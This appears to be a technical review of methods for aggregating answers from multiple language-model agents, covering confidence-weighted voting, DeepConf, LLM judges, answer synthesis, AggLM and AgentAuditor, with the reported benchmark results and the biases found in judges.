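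Weighting votes by confidence can help only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Within-question discrimination measures this by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. Calibration also matters because it determines how much a difference in confidence should count against a difference in votes.

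Even P(True), at 62.3%, is too weak to decide most disputes alone. An arbiter that compared one answer from each side and always chose the more confident one would recover about 62% of outvoted correct answers and lose about 38% of correct majorities, a ratio of 1.65. In the debates run by He and colleagues, an arbiter needed a ratio of 2.9 to beat the majority. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits a result from Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which always choosing the most confident of ten solutions reduced accuracy by 4.5% compared with a plain vote.

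Even weak evidence helps when a vote is tied, because there is no majority to overcome. Using confidence only to break ties gained 1.3% with five samples, compared with 1.6% for the full method. Confidence scores also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better when the scores were further apart, so an arbiter could reasonably override a majority only when the difference in confidence is large.

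### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use token probabilities to find weak points in long chains of reasoning. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a score for each position in the text:

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log P(j), over the k most likely tokens j

The score is high when one token is much more likely than the others. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while two equal probabilities give 0.69. The scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the log-odds formula.

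DeepConf averages confidence scores over the whole solution, its least confident stretches, or its last 2,048 tokens (the tail). It can use this average as a voting weight, and it can also discard the least confident solutions before the vote. Another version saves computation by stopping a solution early if its confidence falls too low.

Fu and colleagues tested three open models on four mathematics competitions and, for two of the models, the science benchmark GPQA. Each vote used 512 solutions. Weighting by average confidence changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.4 percentage points. Most of the gains came from filtering out low-confidence solutions. Counting only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence near the end raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

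The average gain was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-8B, but only about half a point for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The largest gain, from 69.6% to 83.9%, was on a competition with only 30 problems. On the same competition, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong solutions, and suggest that discarding only the least confident 10% is safer.

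### Later tests

Later comparisons also found little benefit from weights alone. The averages in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) imply that DeepConf's weights improved on the plain vote by about 0.6%, while filtering by tail confidence improved on it by about 3.7%. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used 128 solutions per question, DeepConf-style rules changed few results unless they discarded 90% of the solutions. Discarding that many left only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments, and the filter did less well. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of the tasks in a web-browsing benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

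In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured how well several signals separate right from wrong solutions to the same question. They tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science questions. The table summarises the 20 combinations of model and question set. As before, 50% is equal to guessing.

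| Signal | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 53.0% | 43.6% | 60.6% |
| P(True) | 56.6% | 44.1% | 72.4% |
| DeepConf, tail | 56.6% | 34.9% | 75.5% |
| Prefix consistency | 68.8% | 53.7% | 80.1% |

With Ministral3-14B, DeepConf's tail score was below 50% on all four benchmarks, so giving more weight to confident solutions would favour the wrong ones. On the science questions, where the models were least accurate, the tail score was at most 58% with any model. P(True) had a similar problem on Qwen3-1.7B in Sakai and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.47 when guessing would score 0.5.

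Prefix consistency, a method proposed by Iwase and colleagues, tests a solution instead of asking the model about it. The system cuts the reasoning off three-quarters of the way through, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to an answer that recurs. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, right answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. Weighting votes this way typically matched the plain vote's best accuracy with less than a quarter of the computation. However, the method requires access to the full reasoning, which many commercial models do not show.

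*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) found that solution length explains part of DeepConf's success. The study used 500 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions to each from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It measured how well different scores distinguished correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. DeepConf's score for the least confident stretch of a solution achieved 58.5% on harder problems and 62.5% on school problems, while preferring shorter solutions achieved 71.5% and 63.6%. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's score was no better than chance.

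Confidence drifts slowly up and down over a solution, so a longer solution has more chances to reach a low point, even if its reasoning is no worse. Shorter solutions are also more often right, which makes the score appear to measure quality. But this model was much smaller than those Fu and colleagues used, and on the harder problems filtering could barely improve on the vote. The vote was right on 92.0% of them, and at least one of the 16 solutions was right on 92.5%. On the school problems, that gap was seven percentage points, but filtering still gave no consistent improvement.

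Weighting votes by the confidence a model states can beat a plain majority vote. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), it did so among 16 answers from gpt-4.1-nano on classification tasks, and numerical scores worked better than verbal labels. Training a model to state calibrated confidence can also help, though results differ. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) did this with a method called RLCR and found that the weighted vote was better on average over seven datasets. But in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points for a model trained with RLCR, because the model used only a few distinct confidence values. Weighting raised average accuracy by 1.5 points for a model trained with the study's own method.

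### Agents from different model families

Most of these tests combined several answers from one model. Combining answers from different models adds another problem, because 90% confidence may mean something different for each model.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) measured the stated confidence of six models as they matched answers to their authors' ages. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the models, and confidence scores depended much more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more accurate when it was more confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

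DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88% and barely varied, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 68%. If votes were weighted by the log-odds of these averages, one DeepSeek vote would outweigh two Claude votes. Each model would in effect be setting its own trust score.

Recalibration can correct this, but each model needs its own correction, because dividing every agent's log-odds by the same T shrinks both sides by the same factor and never changes the winner. In the earlier example, B loses only if the correction applies mainly to the third agent. *Tool-Augmented Hybrid Ensemble Reasoning with Distillation for Bilingual Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) therefore fits a separate T for each of its three models on held-out questions. It then multiplies each model's corrected confidence by that model's success rate on similar problems.

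If a model's confidence hardly varies, no such correction can make it informative. If a model is reliably more confident when it is wrong, the system could detect this using labelled questions and reverse the scores, but the pattern might not hold on a different task.

### Confident mistakes that agents share

Confidence weighting can strengthen shared errors. If several agents have learned the same falsehood, they may all be confident in it, and each of their votes will then count for more than the vote of a hesitant agent with the right answer.

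There is some evidence that different models can be confident in the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When models from both families chose the same wrong option, their average confidence was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. This happened only 12 times, which is too few to show that the models shared wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

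*Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested confidence filtering in four pools of models whose errors were correlated to different degrees. Filtering raised the vote's accuracy by about half a point in three of the pools, but by only 0.01 points in the one with the most correlated errors, even though right answers had higher typical confidence than wrong ones in every pool.

Recalibrating each agent doesn't correct for shared errors. Suppose two agents always make the same mistakes and each has a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds weighting multiplies their odds to get 81 to 1, but the second vote adds no information, so the true odds are still 9 to 1. The pair would outvote an independent agent with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, or about 32 to 1, even though that agent is more likely to be right.

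Counting the same evidence repeatedly also inflates confidence in the final answer. In one setting in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), counting eight units of evidence per model produced an average confidence of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of the answers were correct. Counting one unit per model lowered confidence to 91.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.7%. Correcting the count can therefore bring confidence closer to accuracy without improving the answers.

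Comparing answers to the same question can help if the shared mistake is less stable than the right answer. Prefix consistency can detect that difference, but less reliably when wrong answers also recur. With GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 61.7% of wrong answers recurred when the model finished the reasoning again. Asking another model to rate the answers has a related weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a model is most easily misled by wrong answers it already finds plausible, so a rater that shares the agents' mistakes may reinforce them.

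The system can also abstain when the evidence is weak. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) analyses votes that return an answer only if it has enough support, and measures the share of returned answers that are right:

trust = P(right answer returned) / (P(right answer returned) + P(wrong answer returned))

In the earlier example of five independent agents, each 70% accurate, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If the system answers only when at least four agents agree, 94.5% of its answers are right, but it answers only 56% of the questions. The others could go to a person or a stronger model.

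Ordinary calibration matters more for abstaining than for choosing between answers, because abstaining requires the system to compare its confidence across questions. If the agents share an error, a confident and unanimous wrong answer will still pass the confidence threshold. The threshold also needs to be checked against known answers. In tests on 40 datasets, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that majority voting understated its chance of being right, while more elaborate methods such as Dawid and Skene's overstated it. With a 90% threshold, majority voting would therefore reject some answers that are reliable enough, and the other methods would accept some that are not.

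## Judges that read and rank all the answers

Confidence weighting reduces each solution to a number, but a judge reads the solutions themselves, so it can respond to a specific mistake. In the pizza problem, a judge that noticed the two mistakes could choose the correct answer even though that answer had lost the vote.

The simplest judge is a single call to a language model, with a prompt that contains the question, all the candidate answers and an instruction. The instruction may ask the judge to select one candidate or to rank them all, in which case software turns the ranking into a decision. It may also ask the judge to synthesize a new answer, which can combine parts of several candidates.

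Only synthesis can exceed the oracle ceiling, because it can produce a correct answer that no agent gave. Some designers still rule it out. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the judge must return the number of one candidate, because a judge that could write freely tended to solve the problem again and give a new answer, often a wrong one. Selection is also easier to train, according to *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), because software can check all the candidates before training starts, whereas every synthesised answer needs a new check.

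### Universal self-consistency

Voting suits answers such as names and numbers, but it doesn't work for summaries or advice, because no two agents write the same text and every answer gets one vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early solution. A model writes several responses, then reads them all and selects the one most consistent with the rest. If the responses are lists, for example, they may all differ, but the model can choose the one whose items appear most often in the others.

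The experiments used eight responses per question from Google's PaLM 2-L or OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Where software could count the answers, the judge did about as well as a vote. With PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for the vote. On a benchmark of database queries, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 45.5% by reading the candidate queries, while a vote based on running them scored 45.6%. On TruthfulQA, whose open-ended questions made a vote impossible, the judge raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score from 62.1% for a single response to 67.7%.

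But a judge that looks for the most consistent response is imitating a vote, so it too will tend to choose a mistake that most responses share. The judge also counts less reliably than software. With 16 responses per question instead of eight, it agreed with the vote less often, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. To choose a correct answer that was outvoted, a judge has to look for the correct answer instead of the most consistent one.

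### Ranking 81,390 pools of candidates

Ji and colleagues tested this kind of judge on 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. About three-quarters came from MMLU-Pro. The rest came from GPQA, the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, the puzzle collection MuSR, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question many times. The researchers drew five pools of eight candidates per question from these answers, for a total of 81,390 pools. They applied every decision rule to the same pools, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rules.

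In a separate call, the same model ranked the eight candidates in each pool. It saw the question, the options and the eight rationales in random order. It was not told which option each candidate had chosen, although a rationale will often make this clear.

Ji and colleagues measured ranking quality by rank AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right candidate ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. This is within-question discrimination with ranks in place of confidence, and guessing again scores 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the judge scored 90.7%. P(True), the best confidence measure in the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, scored 62.3%, but with different models and mostly different tasks.

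To combine the ranking with the vote, the researchers gave each candidate a weight:

weight = (k − i)ᵗ

Here k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's position in the ranking (counting from 0), and t sets the judge's influence. Software adds up the weights of all candidates with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose three of eight candidates are right and the other five all give the same wrong answer. The judge ranks the right candidates first, third and sixth.

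| t | Total for the right answer | Total for the wrong answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Wrong |
| 1 | 17 | 19 | Wrong |
| 2 | 109 | 95 | Right |
| 5 | 40,787 | 20,989 | Right |

When t is 0, every candidate has a weight of 1, so the rule is a plain majority vote. When t is 5, first place has a weight of 32,768 and the other seven places have a combined weight of 29,008, so the first-ranked candidate always wins. Values in between combine voting and judging. For example, when t is 4, first place has a weight of 4,096 and the other seven have a combined weight of 4,676, so seven candidates that agree can still outvote the judge's first choice.

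| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote (t = 0) | 63.82% |
| First-ranked candidate (t = 5) | 69.04% |
| Hybrids (t = 2 to 4) | 70.82–70.95% |

The first-ranked candidate was right more often than the majority answer on all five benchmarks, by between 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.6 on MuSR. The hybrids gained almost another two points overall, so the votes must have contained information that the ranking missed. Varying t between 2 and 4 made little difference, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice.

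The size of the gain may not carry over to an ordinary system, because the method of collecting candidates made them unusually varied. Each prompt asked the model to consider one of the options, and the next prompt named a different one. The model could reject the suggestion, but the prompts probably spread its votes over more options than repeating the same prompt would have. The researchers also kept sampling when a question had too few right or wrong candidates. All but 363 of the 16,278 questions ended up with both right and wrong candidates.

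Results with another model, Mimo v2.5, show how much the candidates matter. When Mimo answered without its optional reasoning step, a vote among 16 candidates scored 20.28%, and DeepSeek's first choice among the same candidates scored 57.73%. With reasoning switched on, the vote scored 61.83% and DeepSeek's choice 64.79%, so the judge's advantage fell from 37 points to three on the same questions. Without reasoning, Mimo may have accepted the suggested options more readily, which would have scattered its votes.

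### When judging beats voting

The judge's advantage over the majority vote depended on what share of a question's candidate answers were correct. The table compares the judge's top-ranked candidate with the majority vote.

| Share of candidates that were right | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 but under 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 |
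| Above 62.5% but under 100% | about 3,240 | −3.22 |

When most candidates are right, a judge has many more chances to overturn a correct majority than to recover a correct answer that was outvoted. Outside a benchmark, the share of correct candidates is unknown, but the vote count gives some indication of it. A hybrid of voting and judging takes this into account automatically, because a large majority is harder to overturn than a small one.

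The judge's advantage over the vote was largest in small pools. With two candidates it was 13.52 points, but when two candidates disagree the vote is a tie, so the judge was being compared with a system that chose at random. The advantage shrank as Ji and colleagues added candidates. With 14 it was 0.75 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 1.55), and with 16 the judge was 0.34 points behind. These tests used the first-ranked candidate, so a hybrid might still have gained something from the larger pools.

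Even with 16 candidates, the judge beat the vote by 20.8 points in pools where some but fewer than a quarter of the candidates were right. In pools with a larger share of right candidates, it trailed the vote by 8.2 points. The judge could therefore still find outvoted right answers in larger pools, but its losses elsewhere cancelled the gains.

Ji and colleagues estimated the cost of judging from the length of the text and DeepSeek's prices. In pools of two to six candidates, each 1,000 additional right answers cost between $0.10 and $0.39. In pools of 14, they cost $6.28, because the same judging produced far fewer of them. These figures exclude the cost of generating the candidates and assume a discount on most of the input. They also appear to leave out the judge's hidden reasoning, so the actual cost was probably higher.

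### Why the ranking failed on the hardest questions

The judge's rank AUC rose with the share of correct candidates. It was halfway between chance (50%) and its highest level when 14.7% of candidates were correct. When correct candidates were rarest, rank AUC fell below 50%, meaning the judge ranked wrong candidates above correct ones more often than not.

To test whether the judge just followed the majority of the rationales it saw, Ji and colleagues gave it pools with exactly two right and six wrong candidates on 12,184 questions. The judge still did worse on questions that the model rarely got right, so the number of right rationales in the prompt can't fully explain the difference.

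The content of the candidates probably matters more. If a model gives a wrong answer on nearly every attempt, its argument for that answer is probably plausible, and the same model may rate the argument highly when it acts as judge. Its rare right answers may come from luck or from a prompt that named the right option, so their rationales may be weak. Blind spots shared by agent and judge are only part of the problem, because Mimo's rankings of DeepSeek's candidates also got worse as right answers became rarer.

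Accuracy still rose by 6.02 points on questions where fewer than 12.5% of the candidates were right. This is partly because the ranking was below chance on only some of these questions, but mainly because the vote is so poor here that even a bad ranking can improve on it. Suppose one of eight candidates is right and the other seven share a wrong answer. The vote is always wrong. A random ranking would put the right candidate first 12.5% of the time, and a judge that did so only 8% of the time would still gain eight points over the vote, because there are no correct majorities for it to override.

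### What the judge uses in a rationale

Ji and colleagues also changed what the judge could see in 713 pools of candidate answers to questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Correct answers were a minority in each pool.

| Information given to the judge | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers and rationales | 68.4% |
| Answers only | 65.4% |
| Rationales only | 65.5% |
| Answers moved to other candidates | 56.8% |
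| Rationales moved to other candidates | 48.2% |

When the researchers attached each rationale to a different candidate, the ranking fell to about chance. They conclude that the judge relies on the link between a rationale and its answer. The result shows that the rationales' content affects the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the judge checks whether a rationale supports its answer, because a judge that scored only the quality of the rationales would also fail after the swap.

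The judge did only three points better when it read the rationales along with the answers than when it read the answers alone. To rank answers without rationales, it has to rely on its own knowledge of the question, so much of its ability in these pools seems to have come from working out the answer itself. A judge that knows little about the subject may therefore gain less from reading good reasoning than we might hope.

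### Discussion before the final decision

In the medical experiment by Ji and colleagues, five DeepSeek agents answered each MedXpertQA question separately. In the "open committee" setup, they then read one another's answers, confidence scores and evidence and answered again, and a judge made the final decision after reading the responses from both rounds. In the "evidence board" setup, the agents answered only once, and software collected their evidence for the judge without showing which answer each piece supported.

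| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote among five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |

The committee scored 1.14 points higher than the vote but used more than twice as many tokens. The evidence board's gain of 0.83 points could be due to chance.

Both formats often failed to report a correct answer that an agent had already given. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the committee still reported the most common answer 73.25% of the time, and the evidence board 59.61%. A majority vote would have reported it every time, so both formats did reject some popular wrong answers. The evidence board rejected more of them but wasn't more accurate overall, which suggests that it also rejected more correct majority answers.

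Longer discussions didn't consistently improve accuracy. In a separate test of four ways of connecting the agents, the researchers forced them to talk for six rounds, which used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer.

### Synthesis or a fresh attempt

When a judge writes a correct answer that none of the agents gave, it may have combined useful steps from several flawed solutions, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem itself. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, distinguished these possibilities by having the same model try the problem again without seeing any candidate solutions.

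The study used Qwen3-4B, four candidates at a time and 60 problems from two mathematics competitions.

| Right candidates among the four | Majority vote | Synthesis | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When all four candidates were wrong, synthesis still produced the right answer 15.5% of the time. The model did better without seeing the candidates, so this result doesn't show that it combined partial solutions. It also wrote less when it saw them, about 1,700 tokens compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. On one of the competitions, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of the candidates' answers, compared with 37.1% when it hadn't seen them.

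Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so persuasive wrong arguments aren't the only cause of the harm. The model can combine information from different candidates when the task is simple enough. In an artificial test where two wrong candidates each contained half of what was needed, synthesizing them gave the right answer 76.7% of the time, while a fresh attempt never did.

Synthesis helped most when exactly one candidate was correct, which is when a vote usually fails. When two or more were correct, synthesis scored lower than the vote, but there were too few problems to rule out chance. Similarly, a judge that ranks answers is most useful when correct answers are present but rare.

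*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that are easier for current models. Each model synthesised an answer from eight of its own solutions. Qwen 3 4B departed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases. Per 100 questions, it therefore corrected a wrong majority answer about 4.1 times and replaced a right one at most 0.7 times. Gemma 3 4B departed from the majority on 7.4% of questions and was right in 81.5% of them. On about 1% of questions, synthesis was right even though all eight solutions were wrong.

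Jayalath and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came just from generating one more answer. When Qwen read a single solution, its accuracy rose only from 79% to 80%. When it read eight, its accuracy reached 85%, compared with 81% for the majority vote. So the other solutions helped, but this test doesn't show whether the model combined their steps or became better at choosing among them.

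For open-ended work, the parts of an answer matter as much as the conclusion, and combining answers can lose good material. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) measured this loss on 100 research tasks, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. Three models answered each task independently. When only one model had covered a point, merging the three answers directly kept it 43.7% of the time. Having a model analyse the answers before writing the final one kept it 51.1% of the time.

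### A judge trained to aggregate

Untrained judges don't reliably improve on simple rules. In *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), a judge that chose among biomedical answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did worse on two tracks than using a single model for every question. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge specifically for this task.

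Their judge, AggLM, started as Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. For each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, the researchers sampled many solutions and divided them into sets of eight. They instructed the judge to read a set, correct mistakes, combine useful ideas and write its own solution. The judge received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made reasoning that earned rewards more likely.

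The researchers tested AggLM on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The table gives average accuracy over the four, in per cent.

| Source of the eight solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Untrained judge | AggLM | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

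Before training, the judge scored about the same as the vote in the first two rows. Training added three to five points, and AggLM beat the vote in every competition. AggLM closed about a third of the gap between the vote and the oracle ceiling for Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, and about 40% for Qwen3-8B's.

The second row shows that a judge can be much weaker than the agents. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 33.0% of these problems alone, but after training it improved on a vote among Qwen3-8B's solutions. In the third row, AggLM scored 19.9% with the weak solutions, less than the 33.0% that the model it came from had scored by reasoning at length with no solutions to read. As in Farmanfarmaian's experiment, a fresh attempt would probably have been better than working from poor candidates, although it would have used more computation.

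The judge needed both easy and hard training examples to learn when to override the majority. Zhao and colleagues called a set of answers hard if its majority answer was wrong and easy if it was right. A judge trained only on hard sets never earns a reward for agreeing with the majority, and it scored 64.2% on the 2024 AIME competition, almost the same as the untrained judge's 63.6%. With one easy set for every two hard ones, the score was 70.7%. With all the available easy sets, it fell to 66.2%, perhaps because following the majority was then usually enough to earn the reward.

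AggLM's advantage over majority voting was largest when even the most common answer had few votes. When most of the solutions agreed, the two methods did about equally well. To judge eight solutions, AggLM wrote only about a third as many tokens as a model solving the problem once, though it also had to read the solutions. Training the solver itself on the same problems helped much less, so the gains didn't come simply from more practice at mathematics.

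In one published example, all the candidate answers were wrong, but AggLM gave the correct answer, 510. Zhao and colleagues say AggLM combined useful strategies from several solutions. In the excerpt, though, the judge's reasoning reaches 510 and then raises the other solutions' disagreement as a concern, which could also mean that it solved the problem from scratch. The study included no comparison that could distinguish between these explanations.

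### Separating solvers from the arbiter

Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Metacognitive Arbitration as Uncertainty Compression in Multi-Agent Language Models*, argue that a judge helps mainly by organising existing reasoning, not by adding new reasoning. In their system, MC-MAS, independent solvers propose answers, and a separate "metacognitive" arbiter, which reasons about the solvers' reasoning, criticises and consolidates their answers.

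Rahman and Qian tested the system on four reasoning benchmarks. Besides accuracy, they measured semantic novelty, which is the amount of new content the arbiter adds, and entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is high when several answers seem about equally likely and low when one stands out. They also counted confident mistakes.

The arbiter added little new content but consistently reduced uncertainty (entropy) and overconfident errors. Accuracy improved only modestly, and the gain varied by benchmark. Having fewer overconfident errors is useful for a system that can abstain or pass a question to a person. The lower uncertainty is weaker evidence of quality, because any rule that settles on one answer reduces uncertainty, even if the answer is wrong.

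Limited novelty also fits the other results on synthesis. Farmanfarmaian found that a model wrote far less when it had candidate answers to read, as did Zhao and colleagues. On many disputed questions, a model told to synthesise the answers may therefore come close to just selecting one.

### Position, length and self-preference

Judges can also favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt, whether or not it is right. This is called position bias. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order, as Ji and colleagues did. Shuffling stops the judge from always favouring the same agent, but a candidate can still win on any one question because of its place. In Chen and colleagues' tests of universal self-consistency, accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 0.3 points between random orders. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that sensitivity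 to order varied widely among models.

The same study found that judges were even more vulnerable to length bias, a preference for longer responses with the same meaning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of how wordy a response was tracked its actual length more closely than people's ratings did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.44 respectively. This does not show that models prefer longer responses. In arbitration, such a preference could lead judges to favor wrong answers, because Mallappa found that shorter solutions to the same problem were more often right.

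Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. It can't affect the choice when all the candidates come from one model, as in the main experiment by Ji and colleagues, but it matters when one model in a mixed group also acts as judge. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

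*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures self-preference by comparing the ranks that different judges give to the same response, after correcting for position. Suppose a model ranks its own answers 1.8 on average, where 1 is best, and other judges rank them 2.0. Only the difference of 0.2 counts as self-preference. A strong model therefore isn't penalised for ranking its own good answers highly, and self-preference can still be detected in a weak model whose answers rank poorly. A judge that wrote none of the candidate answers avoids direct self-preference, but it may still favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this family preference as a separate problem and cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

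## Arbiters that keep the vote unless evidence favours another answer

When Cai and colleagues sampled 24 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Qwen3-4B, the most frequent answer was right and the runner-up wrong on 680 questions. The reverse was true on 36. To break even, an arbiter choosing between the two answers must therefore overturn wrong majorities at about 19 times the rate at which it overturns correct ones. If it corrected half of the 36 wrong majorities, overturning 18 of the 680 correct ones, or 2.6%, would cancel the gain.

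Given these odds, it makes sense to keep the majority answer unless specific evidence favours another. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways. AgentAuditor compares solutions where they diverge, ARBITER-Delta has the same model attempt the problem again, and Minority Sentinel looks at how the agents behaved in a debate.

### AgentAuditor

A long solution may contain only one mistake that matters. AgentAuditor, built by Yang and colleagues, looks for that mistake by lining up the agents' solutions and finding where they diverge.

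It first splits each solution into steps, each containing one operation or claim. An embedding model turns every step into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then builds a tree by adding the solutions one at a time. Starting at the root, it compares a solution's next step with the steps that already branch off from that point. If the closest match is similar enough, the solution follows that branch, and the numbers stored there move slightly towards the new step:

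new μ = (1 − ρ) × old μ + ρ × h

Here μ is the stored list, h is the list for the new step, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far μ moves. If no existing step is similar enough, the solution starts a new branch. Agents that reason the same way in different words should end up on the same path, so their solutions appear once instead of several times.

In the pizza problem, all three agents plan to add up the slices and convert them into pizzas. The tree first forks where one agent adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together. It forks again where another agent counts Kate among the people eating.

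At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the problem, the last shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It also sees how many agents support each branch and what they answered, but the prompt describes the answers as a hint and tells the auditor to judge the reasoning, not its popularity. The auditor checks the arithmetic, the logic, the conditions in the question and any added assumptions, then picks a branch and states its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the system drops the other branches and moves to the next fork. Otherwise it keeps several branches and has the auditor compare the surviving solutions in full at the end. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed this fallback, because one bad early choice could then permanently eliminate the right answer.

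Because it reads short extracts, AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a plain judge that read every solution. But two steps that differ only in one number may look similar enough to merge, which would hide an arithmetic mistake, and the auditor can miss an error that comes after the extract ends.

### Training against deference to the majority

An auditor that sees how many agents support each branch may simply side with the larger group. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues train it with pairs of responses to the same fork. The preferred response picks the branch that leads to the right answer, and the rejected one picks a branch that leads to a wrong answer. Training minimises a standard loss, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO):

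loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred response rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected one.

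The first version of the method took its training pairs only from questions where the majority was wrong and another agent was right. In eight comparisons on GSM8K and AMC, a set of competition problems, it scored between 1.1 and 2.4 points higher than DPO on ordinary preference data. However, an auditor could get all of these examples right by learning to side with the minority. The revised version uses any fork where at least one branch leads to the right answer, balances the pairs to discourage following the majority, and shuffles the branches. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with AggLM, which needed examples of correct majorities as well as wrong ones.

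### How well AgentAuditor chooses

Yang and colleagues scored AgentAuditor separately on questions where the majority was right and questions where only a minority was right. They compared it with a plain judge and with a model that reads the candidates and then solves the problem again. The last column shows the share recovered divided by the share lost.

| | Correct majorities kept | Outvoted correct answers recovered | Ratio |
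|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain judge | 89.60% | 6.70% | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, solving again | 76.87% | 34.65% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K, AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 24 |
| AMC, plain judge | 83.33% | 72.73% | 4.4 |
| AMC, solving again | 75.00% | 3.64% | 0.15 |
| AMC, AgentAuditor | 91.67% | 81.82% | 9.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor improves on the vote as long as there are no more than 24 correct majorities for every correct answer that was outvoted. The judge's break-even ratio is only 0.64, which is worse than the ratio of 1 that an arbiter would get by overriding at random.

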